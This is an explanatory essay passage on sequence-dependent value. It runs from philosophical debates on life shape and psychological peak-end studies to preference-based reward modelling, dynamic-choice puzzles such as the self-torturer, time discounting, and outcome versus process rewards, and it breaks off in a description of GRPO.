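The order of a plan's good and bad days can also make the plan better or worse. Reversing a list of daily scores leaves the total unchanged, so anyone who prefers one order thinks the total leaves something out. Philosophers have mostly discussed this preference as it applies to whole lives. Psychologists have asked people to choose between short painful episodes and found preferences that are much harder to defend. Both lines of work matter to engineers, who often train AI systems on people's judgements about which of two sequences is better.

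### Two lives with the same moments

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman describes two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood, a troubled youth and early setbacks, then improves, with success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through a disastrous middle age to a miserable old age. Each moment in one life has an equally good moment in the other, so the totals are equal. Velleman thinks most people would still judge the improving life better.

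Larry Temkin gives numbers for a similar pair of lives, in a passage that Dorsey quotes in *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (2015). Each life has five twenty-year periods. Well-being is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in the first life, and 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 in the second. Both total 250. If well-being in the last period of the declining life were 12 instead of 10, that life would total 252, and someone who judges lives by their totals would have to prefer it.

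Velleman argues that even people who disagree with his verdict should find it reasonable to entertain, whereas additivity would rule it out from the start. But a claim can be reasonable to entertain and still be false. He also appeals to how we read biographies. If well-being were additive, fifteen good years at the start would permanently raise the lowest value the life could end up with, but he says nobody who reads about a happy childhood thinks it limits how badly the life might turn out. A defender of totals can reply that the happy years still happened, whatever disasters came later.

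People may not accept that the moments are equal, because they may assume that success feels better, and misery worse, to an adult than to a child. Velleman doubts this, because people who prefer the improving life would say they prefer it because it gets better, not because the best retirement is happier than the best childhood. But his reply assumes that people know why they prefer what they do, and the experiments described below give some reason to doubt that.

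### Why improvement appeals

Michael Slote compares a politician who comes to power late, after years out of office, with one who succeeds young and then loses power for good. He finds the first more fortunate, and concludes that goods count for more when they come later in life. Velleman agrees that the first is more fortunate but disagrees about why. He argues that a politician who knew only that he would have ten years of success would probably not care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties. The politician would start to care if he learned that the late success would complete a slow ascent and the early success would precede a sudden fall. Winning an election after years of effort would also make his life better than winning the lottery and retiring would, even if he were equally well off afterwards.

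Dorsey develops this into his *Relational View*, on which improvement has no value in itself but is often a sign of something valuable, such as a long-term project in which early efforts contributed to later success. He tests the view on cases where there is improvement but no project. On the "lost weekend", he enjoys a football game on Friday, drinks too much, feels terrible on Saturday and only slightly better on Sunday. On the "found weekend", he drinks too much on Thursday, feels terrible on Friday and slightly better on Saturday, and enjoys a game on Sunday. From Friday to Sunday, the found weekend improves and the lost weekend declines, but it's hard to believe that this makes either one better.

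Dorsey answers the possible objection that order matters over a life but not over a weekend by imagining a person who exists only from Friday to Sunday. This is a strange case to rely on. He also notes that Joshua Glasgow, who thinks losing well-being is bad in itself, accepts that the found weekend is better. Another of Dorsey's cases is harder to dismiss because it covers whole lives. Two people spend their lives attached to machines that give them nothing but bare sensory pleasure. One machine raises the pleasure twice a year and the other lowers it. The totals are the same, and the order doesn't seem to matter.

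The view also explains why some lives seem no worse for peaking early. John Riggins had his greatest success in American football at 33, while Jack McKeon won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies. Dorsey sees no reason to prefer McKeon's life merely because its high point came later, since each man peaked at a typical age for his kind of career.

If Dorsey is right, a designer shouldn't reward rising daily scores for their own sake. Suppose that over five days the staff get 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of use from one database plan and 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 from another. The first may well be better, because the rise is evidence that the agent is building something the company will still have on day six. But if both plans leave the company with the same database, the order of the scores is no further reason to prefer either plan.

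### Whether the moments were really equal

Because a long project involves many moments, Velleman concludes that the Relational View rules out adding moments up. His conclusion requires a further premise, that how someone fares at a moment doesn't depend on how that moment relates to others. Dorsey rejects this premise. Like Kauppinen, he thinks success is worth more to someone who has earned it. Winning the Heisman Trophy, a major award in American college football, would be worth more to a player who had worked for years than to somebody who wandered in and won it by chance. Moments that look equal may therefore differ in value because of what surrounds them. If so, the improving life may contain more total well-being after all.

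This lets the slice scores still add up to the value of the whole, but it makes them harder to find. The trophy example shows at most that a moment's value can depend on the past. Dorsey also thinks that O. J. Simpson's Heisman win was worth less to Simpson at the time because of his later public disgrace. On that view, nobody could have scored that day correctly until decades later.

Dorsey concludes that the appeal of improving lives can't settle whether the value of a life is a sum, because a view that counts these relations in the value of the moments can rank lives exactly as a view that counts them only in the value of the whole does. He doesn't claim to have shown that well-being is additive.

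### Improvement without violating Future Dominance

Even someone who values improvement for its own sake can accept Future Dominance. In Temkin's pair, each life is ahead in two of the five periods, so the principle doesn't rank them.

If we add to each total half the difference between the last period and the first, the improving life scores 290 and the declining life 210. The new score is still a sum over times, with the first period multiplied by ½ and the last by 1½. A bonus for overall gain can therefore be arithmetically the same as giving later goods more weight.

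A penalty for falls is different. Suppose we subtract half of every fall from one day to the next from the total, with no bonus for rises. The table compares two options for days two and three, each following either a bad or a good day one.

| Score on day one | Days two and three at 2, then 4 | Days two and three at 5, then 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 11 |

After a day at 0, the first option has no falls and scores 6, while the second falls by 3 and scores 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. After a day at 6, the falls add up to 4 under either option, so both lose 2 and the second ranks higher because its total is higher. The ranking of the options for the last two days therefore depends on the first day, so the ranking isn't separable, and no separate scores for the three days can reproduce it.

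The rule still satisfies Future Dominance. Raising one day by 1 adds 1 to the total and makes the next fall at most 1 larger, which subtracts at most ½, so the score always goes up. Subtracting *twice* every fall would violate the principle, as subtracting twice the gap between the best and worst days did. A preference for improvement conflicts with the principle only if it is strong enough to make someone refuse a better day to avoid the fall after it.

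Velleman's own explanation conflicts with Future Dominance for another reason. He thinks two lives can have the same daily scores in the same order and still differ in value, for example if one person learns from a misfortune and the other reads an encyclopedia after one. No rule based only on daily scores can distinguish such lives.

### Adding a milder ending to pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students at the University of California to hold a hand in cold water. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to about 15°C, which most still found painful. The researchers varied which trial came first. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose the long one.

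The students also used a dial to report their discomfort from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was about the same in both trials, 8.4 in the short one and 8.3 in the long one. During the long trial's extra 30 seconds, the average fell by 2.65. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, 6 chose the short one. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

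On average, the students correctly remembered that the long trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with what they chose. They also tended to say, wrongly, that it had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its coldest.

To explain the choice, Kahneman and colleagues propose the *peak-end rule*, which says that people judge an episode mainly by its worst moment and its last one. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people saw discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly made every five minutes. People judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second series adds five more minutes of discomfort to the first.

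| Rule | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 | Worse episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total discomfort | 15 | 19 | Longer |
| Average of worst and last | 8 | 6 | Shorter |
| Average of all the ratings | 5 | 4.75 | Shorter |

The shorter episode is also worse under an ordinary average. So these choices are good evidence that people don't add up discomfort, but not that they give the ending special weight.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested a milder ending to the procedure. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a usual colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. On a scale from 0 to 10, pain in the last few minutes was 1.7 with the modified procedure and 2.5 with the usual one. Patients who had the modified procedure later rated their total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9 for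 the others.

The evidence that this changed their behaviour is weaker. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of patients in the modified group and 48% in the other group returned for another colonoscopy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and any abnormal findings, the modified group's odds of returning were 41% higher (95% confidence interval 2% to 96%).

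The same trial gives some support to the simpler explanation. The discomfort patients remembered had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain during the procedure, 0.44 with the worst pain, 0.33 with the final pain, and only 0.10 with duration. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's later evaluations. This was about as strong as the effect of the overall average, while duration had essentially no effect. So the evidence that people neglect duration is stronger than the evidence that they use the peak and the end instead of the average.

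Endings also seem to matter less in ordinary life than in painful episodes. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of peaks and ends on judgements of everyday well-being depended on how they worded the question and whether they defined peaks and ends as moments, days or weeks. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) describes research in three countries where the way a day ended had little effect on how people judged the whole day. The average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, predicted their judgements best. It also reports that the peak and the end stop predicting judgements well somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event.

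### Whether the choice is a mistake

A student who takes the short trial spends the next 30 seconds with their hand out of the water, so both options cover the same 90 seconds. They are equally unpleasant for the first 60, and the long trial is worse for the last 30. If nothing later differs, Future Dominance implies that the short trial is better, and we don't need to decide how to compare episodes of different lengths.

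Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) defend a closely related rule, *temporal monotonicity*, by which adding moments of misery makes an experience worse. They think it has "the force of a logical principle". Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. They doubt that any student, after 60 seconds at 14°C, would have turned down a dry towel to keep a hand in slowly warming water.

The best defence of choosing the long trial is that it leaves a less unpleasant memory, which might be worth 30 seconds of mild pain. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the students chose it because they remembered it more favourably, not to get a better memory. They are probably right about the students' motives, but this doesn't show that the long trial was worse for them. That depends on how much the memory matters, and a memory of cold water presumably matters very little.

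A milder memory of a painful procedure can benefit patients if it makes them willing to come back for cancer screening. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, accepts this benefit but argues that doctors who prolong pain without saying so fail to respect patients' autonomy. If doctors did explain, the effect might disappear. Kahneman and colleagues point out that patients who only heard the two procedures described would probably refuse the extra pain, while most of those who had experienced both would choose to repeat the longer one. We usually trust people who have tried both options, but these patients are judging from the memory that causes the problem.

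Velleman's reasons for preferring an improving life don't justify the students' choice. The warmer water doesn't redeem the first minute or complete anything that began in it, so their case is much closer to Dorsey's pleasure machines. A more promising defense is that people need a shortcut because, as *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* observes, adding up the pleasure of every moment isn't normally feasible. But a shortcut that generally works well can still give the wrong answer, and the students could have found the right one by noticing that the long trial was the short trial with more pain added.

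### From comparisons to step rewards

Many reward models learn from judgements like these. Often, a person watches two *segments*, or stretches of an agent's behaviour, and says which is better. Watching someone else's experience doesn't seem to remove the bias. Kahneman and colleagues report that in an earlier colonoscopy study, the attending doctors and nurses also judged patients' discomfort mainly by its worst and final moments, regardless of how long the procedure took.

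The usual way to fit a reward model, which Paul Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, assumes that people compare sums. If Σr(σ) is the sum of the step rewards in segment σ, the probability that a person prefers σ₁ to σ₂ is:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−[Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂)])

The probability is ½ when the sums are equal and about 0.88 when the first sum is higher by 2. The engineers don't know the step rewards in advance, so they record many choices and search for the rewards that make those choices most probable.

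If people don't choose between episodes by summing the rewards of their steps, the fitted rewards can be badly wrong. Suppose an engineer applied this formula to the judgement that an episode with discomfort levels of 2, 5, 8 is worse than one with 2, 5, 8, 4. The first three steps appear in both episodes and cancel out, so the formula gives this judgement a probability above one half only if a step with a discomfort of 4 has a positive reward. An agent trained on that reward would increase its total by adding as many such steps as it could.

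Comparing only segments of equal length prevents this error but not all similar ones. The discomfort sequences 8, 5, 2 and 2, 5, 8 have the same length, and they have the same total reward if the reward at each step depends only on discomfort. If people always prefer the milder ending, the formula can predict their answers no better than chance. When the state records other things, such as what the agent does last, the search may also wrongly attribute people's preference for the milder ending to those things.

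### Judging a segment by where it leads

People who watch a segment can reasonably care about how it ends, because the ending shows what is likely to happen next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one segment, the car starts out safe and ends up about to crash. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher sum of rewards because it stops before the crash, while the second includes the penalty for the scrape. Knox and colleagues still expect people to prefer the second.

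They propose that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that anyone could expect to get from state s onwards. When every action has a predictable result, the regret of a segment is:

regret(σ) = V*(start) − [Σr(σ) + V*(end)]

The probability of preferring σ₁ is then:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−[regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)])

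For example, suppose a robot loses 1 for every step it takes and starts five steps from its goal.

| Segment | Sum of rewards | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The sums are equal, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each segment half the time. The regret formula predicts that they will choose the steps towards the goal 98% of the time.

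When results depend partly on luck, Knox and colleagues compare each action's expected result with that of the best action. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket at bad odds has positive regret even if the ticket wins. They grant that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or how the question is asked may influence which they judge.

Knox and colleagues tested the two formulas by recruiting people online to judge a delivery van on a ten-by-ten map. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small gains and losses for coins, roadblocks and road surfaces. Participants learned these values as sums of money and practised driving before they compared pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

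The regret formula predicted people's preferences better than the sum formula. On choices held back from the fitting, its average loss (a measure of error) was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the sum formula and 0.69 for guessing. The regret formula gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, against 54% for the sum formula and 50% for guessing, so both formulas left a lot unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in sums, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more.

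The researchers also trained reward functions on the preferences. With plenty of data, both formulas led to nearly optimal driving, but with less data the regret formula did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the sum formula, and without them that formula produced driving worse than random moves.

Sums have another weakness when jobs vary in length. Engineers can't detect a constant added to every step's reward from comparisons between segments of equal length. But adding 2 would turn the robot's loss of 1 per step into a gain of 1, and the robot would then do best by never reaching its goal. Knox and colleagues prove that engineers can recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one if they have unlimited preferences that follow the regret formula; the sum formula doesn't guarantee this.

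The regret formula assumes that people can recognise good behaviour. On a small map, they can see fairly easily whether a van is heading the right way. It would be much harder to tell from several hundred commands whether a coding agent has made the rest of its job easier, and a judge who can't tell may rely on whatever is easy to see at the end.

Regret is also a sum over steps, but its terms depend on forecasts, so they aren't slice scores. If people judge by regret and engineers fit the sum formula, the numbers the engineers call rewards measure how much each action gives up compared with the best one, which is called the *optimal advantage*. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. If the engineers learned the optimal advantage perfectly, an agent that maximised it would still act as well as possible, because the best action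 at each step gives up nothing. But it wouldn't measure how good things are at that step. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method for fine-tuning language models on preferences can be derived from either formula, so engineers can use it without deciding which one describes people's judgements.

That training usually treats a complete response as a single step, so a person's judgement of the whole becomes one score, including any undue weight they gave the ending.

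The two formulas agree about complete runs that start from the same state, if actions have predictable results. V*(start) is the same for both runs, and no reward is left to collect after the end, so only the sums can differ. Later consequences can therefore justify giving extra weight to the end of a short clip, but not to the end of a finished job. Suppose two agents complete the same five-day migration and leave identical databases. One causes an outage on each of the first three days, and the other causes a single, equally severe outage on the last day. Someone who judges by the worst moment and the ending will prefer the first agent, although its outages made the staff lose three times as much work.

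Neither formula can fix the problem with mixed date formats, because for complete runs both compare sums of step rewards. The engineer still has to add the format to the state or fit a single score to each complete migration.

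## When every step looks best and the whole plan is bad

An agent that ranks finished plans correctly can still carry out a bad one, because it acts one step at a time, choosing the best of a few options at each step. Sometimes it's hard to find a mistake in any of these choices, yet together they produce a plan that the agent itself ranks near the bottom.

### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. The dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he can try out all the settings. He must then return to the one he was on and either stay there or move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, but the highest ones are excruciating.

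At setting n, the man compares stopping at n + 1 with stopping at n. The two settings feel the same, and the higher one pays $10,000 more, so he moves up. The same reasoning applies at every setting, so after 1,000 weeks he has $10 million and is in agony. He would now gladly give back the money to return to 0. Each week he had compared only neighboring settings, never 1,000 with 0.

His preferences form a loop, since he prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers 0 to 1,000. Such loops can also cost money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar each time to trade for one he prefers. If he starts with $100, after three trades he has his original computer and $97.

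No score for finished plans can reproduce a loop of preferences. If U(1,000) is lower than U(0), U must fall somewhere in between, and a man who compared neighbouring settings by U would stop before the first drop. For example, suppose U(n) = n − n²/800, measured in units of $10,000. This score peaks at n = 400. Moving to 401 would bring in another $10,000, but the extra pain would count as a loss of $10,012.50, so he stops. He can't feel that extra pain, though, so anyone who gives him a consistent score must accept that an unnoticeable change can be worse for him than missing out on $10,000.

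In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore argues that telling the man to get better preferences doesn't answer the question, which is what he should do with the ones he has and may be unable to change. If we judge the first move by what he *could* do next, he should leave 0, because he could stop at 1. If we judge it by what he *would* do next, and he would carry on to 1,000, he should stay at 0 and forgo even the first painless $10,000. Portmore rejects both answers. He argues that the man can make some of the moves only by responding inappropriately to his reasons, and that nobody ought to do something if that is the only way they can do it. This allows the man to stop, but it's hard to see why the move from 400 would be inappropriate if the move from 399 wasn't.

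The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, describe an everyday version of the puzzle in which someone takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing won't stop them finishing the memo, but enough seconds will. Similarly, an agent with a month to migrate a database may find that no single extra minute of patching the old one determines whether it finishes the migration.

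### The ever-improving wine

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. A bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever, and the puzzle is when to drink it.

Suppose the owner is immortal. Each day she compares drinking the wine today with drinking it tomorrow. Tomorrow's wine is better, so she waits, and she never drinks it. Drinking it on any day would have been better than never drinking it, but she didn't make that comparison.

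The owner's preferences don't form a loop, because we can score every plan by the quality of the wine she drinks, say 100n/(n + 1) if she drinks it on day n. The scores for successive days are 50, 67, 75 and so on, approaching 100, but waiting forever scores 0. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) calls this pattern "discontinuity at infinity". The owner is right each day that drinking tomorrow is better than drinking today, but waiting doesn't commit her to drinking tomorrow, when she will have the same reason to wait again.

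*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a version in which the reasoning is harder to fault. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve can take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden, and staying matters more to her than any amount of apple. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, since one piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

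Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Eve need not take every piece if she chooses them all at once. With finitely many possible selections, one would be best, and it would include every piece that is worth taking whatever else she takes. With infinitely many pieces, there is always a better selection than the one she picks. But if she chooses piece by piece, and is sure that no choice will influence the later ones, they accept that rationality requires her to take every piece. They attribute her expulsion to her inability to commit herself, not to irrationality.

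A last day would solve the wine puzzle, because the owner would drink the wine then. Discounting can also solve it. If the wine is worth n on day n and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the discounted value n × 0.9ⁿ is highest on days 9 and 10, which tie. On day 10, drinking now is worth 10 and waiting a day is worth 9.9, so she drinks. This works only because she cares less about later wine. If the wine got 20% better every day, she would wait forever at the same discount factor, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1.

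Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that sophisticated agents in the real world shouldn't expect to find a best plan either. If an office robot finds it better to deliver a document to one office than to another, it can reverse the comparison by adding a useful errand, such as recharging its battery, to the second plan. It can then add the errand to the first plan too. Pollock proposes merging all the plans the agent has adopted and asking whether a change would raise the expected value of the whole collection. This is sensible for the robot but doesn't help with the wine, because each postponement raises the value of the collection.

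### A preference that reverses

The self-torturer and the owner of the wine have the same preferences throughout. An agent can also go wrong because its preferences change over time. Suppose it can have a reward worth 10 on day 10 or one worth 15 on day 11, and it divides the value of any future reward by 1 plus the delay in days.

| Day of judgement | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 11 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
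| Day 0 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 15/12 = 1.25 | 15 |
| Day 9 | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 | Neither |
| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 | 10 |

On day 0 the agent plans to wait for the reward of 15. On day 10 it takes the reward of 10 instead, though it has learned nothing new and the rewards haven't changed. The extra day cuts a reward's value by a twelfth when the delay grows from ten days to eleven, but by half when it grows from zero to one.

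Exponential discounting avoids this because an extra day always has the same proportional effect. On day t, the two rewards are worth 10γ^(10−t) and 15γ^(11−t). Dividing the second value by the first gives 1.5γ, which doesn't depend on t. An agent with γ above ⅔ therefore prefers the 15 every day, and one with γ below ⅔ prefers the 10 every day.

The economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that only exponential discounting has this property, and many economists concluded that it is the only rational way to discount. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, finds a gap in this argument. On day 0, an agent can prefer 10 now to 15 tomorrow and also prefer 15 on day 11 to 10 on day 10. These preferences are about different pairs of rewards, and the agent changes its mind only if it ranks the same pair differently on a later date. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting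 from Temporal Neutrality* adds that nobody can exploit someone who sticks to the first ranking. If our agent still used the weights 1/11 and 1/12 on day 10, it would wait for the 15. It reverses its preference because it restarts the count of days each time it chooses.

People can change how they rank rewards over time without violating stationarity, the condition that delaying both rewards equally doesn't change which one a person prefers. Callender reports an experiment in rural Nigeria in which 43.4% of participants changed their ranking of the same rewards between two dates, but only about half of these people had also violated stationarity. Some of the others had unexpectedly lost income, which is a good reason to want money sooner. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a good plan. An agent that discounts exponentially with a γ of 0.1 may consistently follow a plan that ruins it within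 a week.

### The Procrastinator's Peril

Exponential discounting doesn't protect an agent that has two aims with different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows this with an agent that can work or play at each step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so the agent cares much more about playing now than later. Working gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding up its discounted rewards from play and work.

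| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + … | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The agent ranks playing once and then working forever highest, so it plays. At the next step it recalculates the values, gets the same table and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, the worst of the four plans. At every step it compared playing once more before starting work (3.20) with starting at once (3.00), but it never compared playing forever (1.00) with working forever (3.00).

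The agent's standard changes between the first two steps. At the first step, it values playing at the second step at 0.25 and working at 0.27, so it plans to work. When the second step arrives, it values playing at 0.5 and working at 0.3.

Pitis proves that every other way of combining the aims either has the same problem or breaks a plausible requirement. The separate aims and the combined ranking must all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and dynamic consistency, which means that today's ranking of tomorrow's options matches tomorrow's ranking. The combined ranking must also satisfy *Pareto indifference*, a minimal form of fairness to the aims, by ranking two prospects equally whenever every aim does. The method must work for any set of aims and ignore none of them. If the discount factors can differ, no ranking that depends only on the current state and what follows meets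 all these requirements.

The central step is short. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ (plus a constant), with the same weights in every state. Suppose two ways of continuing after today's action differ in value by d₁ for one aim and d₂ for the other, as judged tomorrow. If the combined ranking has a discount factor γ, then judging the same difference today gives:

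γ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) = w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂

If the continuations differ only for the first aim, d₂ is 0, so γ must equal γ₁. If they differ only for the second, γ must equal γ₂. Both can be true only if the two aims have the same discount factor.

So fairly combining aims with different time preferences requires rewards that depend on history. Pitis does this by multiplying each aim's weight by that aim's discount factor after every step. In the example, the weights start at 1 and become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. At the second step, playing once more and then working forever is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working forever is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned.

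Adding one number per aim to the state makes the rewards Markov again. In this example, the state only needs to include the number of steps that have passed, because the discount factors are constant. If they depended on the agent's actions, the state would also need some record of those actions. Giving every aim the same discount factor would also avoid the problem, but someone would have to justify overriding the aims' time preferences, and Pitis leaves open whether there is a correct discount factor to impose.

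### One fixed score and a memory

The agent that reversed its preference and the procrastinator both score plans additively each time they make a choice. Additive scoring therefore doesn't guarantee consistency over time, and an agent can be consistent without it.

The rule that subtracts half of every fall from the total isn't additive. After a 6 on day one, as before, continuing with 2 and then 4 scores 10 in all, and continuing with 5 and then 2 scores 11, so the agent plans the second. On day two, an agent that remembers the 6 gets the same scores and follows its plan. An agent that has forgotten day one scores only the days ahead, which gives 6 for the first option and 5.5 for the second. It switches to the first option, and its whole plan scores 10 instead of 11.

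The same argument works for any whole-trajectory score U that stays fixed. Let h be the history so far, and suppose the best way to continue is action a followed by c. After taking a, the agent compares U(h·a·c) with the score of every alternative that begins with h·a. It made the same comparisons before acting, and the scores have not changed. If some other continuation d now scored higher than c, then a followed by d would have been the better plan from the start.

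Under Richard Bellman's *principle of optimality*, the rest of a best plan is itself a best plan from whatever situation the agent has reached. A planner can therefore work backwards, finding the best last step for each situation, then the best step before that, and so on. U doesn't have to be a sum, but the description of a situation must include everything in the past that affects how U ranks the options. A long record of the past can make the calculation impractical without making the agent inconsistent.

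The argument also covers uncertainty if the agent maximises the expected value of U. Events that might have happened but didn't would have contributed the same amount to each remaining option, so they don't affect which one is best. If the agent penalises the variance of the outcome, however, what might have happened does affect how good each option is. Learning something new can also make the agent change its plan, but that isn't a reversal if it would have planned in advance to respond that way.

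The self-torturer has no such score, since his preferences form a loop. The owner of the wine has one, but there is no best plan. The other two agents change their scores at every step, and they could avoid their trouble by keeping the score they started with.

### Sticking to plans, foreseeing choices and binding oneself

Some agents, including people, can't keep their standard fixed. One remedy is *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and following it even when another option looks better. A resolute agent in the reversal example waits for the 15 on day 11, although on day 10 it would rather have the 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces versions of this view to Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen. Bratman thinks planners should consider how they will see things at the end of the plan, which would give the self-torturer a reason to choose a stopping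 point and keep to it.

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, objects that this can't be justified if the agent's preferences set the standard for what it should do. On day 10 the agent prefers the 10, so waiting is a mistake by that standard, however good the plan looked on day 0. If the day 10 preference misrepresents what the agent really wants, the agent usually has a reason to ignore it whether or not it made a plan. This is a strong objection to resolutions as a general remedy, though it is compatible with resisting temptation.

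Gauthier and McClennen also accept a consequence that many people find absurd. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day. By the afternoon you either have the money or you don't, so drinking gains you nothing. Gauthier and McClennen say that if you were right to adopt the plan, you should still drink the toxin.

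Strict resoluteness also makes the agent follow its first-day preferences on every later day. Pitis thinks this is wrong over long horizons, because preferences change, and proposes letting the influence of earlier preferences fade. In one version of the Procrastinator's Peril, the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten steps. If earlier preferences keep 98% of their influence at each step, the agent plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step. Judged by its first-day preferences, this plan is worth 3.198, only 0.002 less than playing once and working forever.

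Under *sophisticated choice*, by contrast, the agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. This stops it from relying on plans it will later abandon, but the outcome can be just as bad. Suppose the procrastinator expects to play from tomorrow onwards whatever it does today. Playing today is then worth 1.00, while working today is worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.80, so it plays. The procrastinator would work today only if it thought that today's choice would influence later ones, for example because one day of play would lead to playing forever. The wine example raises another difficulty, because a sophisticated agent normally predicts its last choice first and works backwards, and the wine's owner has no last choice.

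The agent can also bind itself by removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The agent may have to give up some reward to bind itself. On day 0, our agent values the 10 it expects to take at 0.91, the same as it would value 10.9 on day 11. It would therefore give up as much as 4.1 of the 15 to make sure that it waits, whereas an agent that kept its original standard would get the full 15. Binding may also prevent the agent from changing its plan if new information justifies it.

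Binding also doesn't settle which plan an agent should choose. Eve could bind herself to take exactly a million pieces of apple, but a million and one would be better. Her commitment would have to be almost perfectly reliable, too. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the observation that even a tiny independent chance of a lapse at each later piece would make it fail. If that chance were one in ten million, she would still take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

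## Training agents on outcomes, on steps, or on both

Even when the method for scoring whole plans is fixed, an agent has to learn which steps lead to good plans, and this is hard when the score arrives only at the end. If a migration fails after three hundred commands, the failure doesn't show whether command 12 or command 290 caused it. Working out how much each step contributed to a later result is called *credit assignment*.

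Engineers can give an agent an *outcome reward* for the final result, *process rewards* for individual steps, or both. A program can sometimes calculate these rewards, for example by running a test suite. When it can't, engineers train an *outcome reward model* or a *process reward model* to predict them.

### One result for hundreds of steps

GRPO, a common method for training language models on outcomes, compares several attempts at the same task. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an attempt with reward r_i gets the score

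A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

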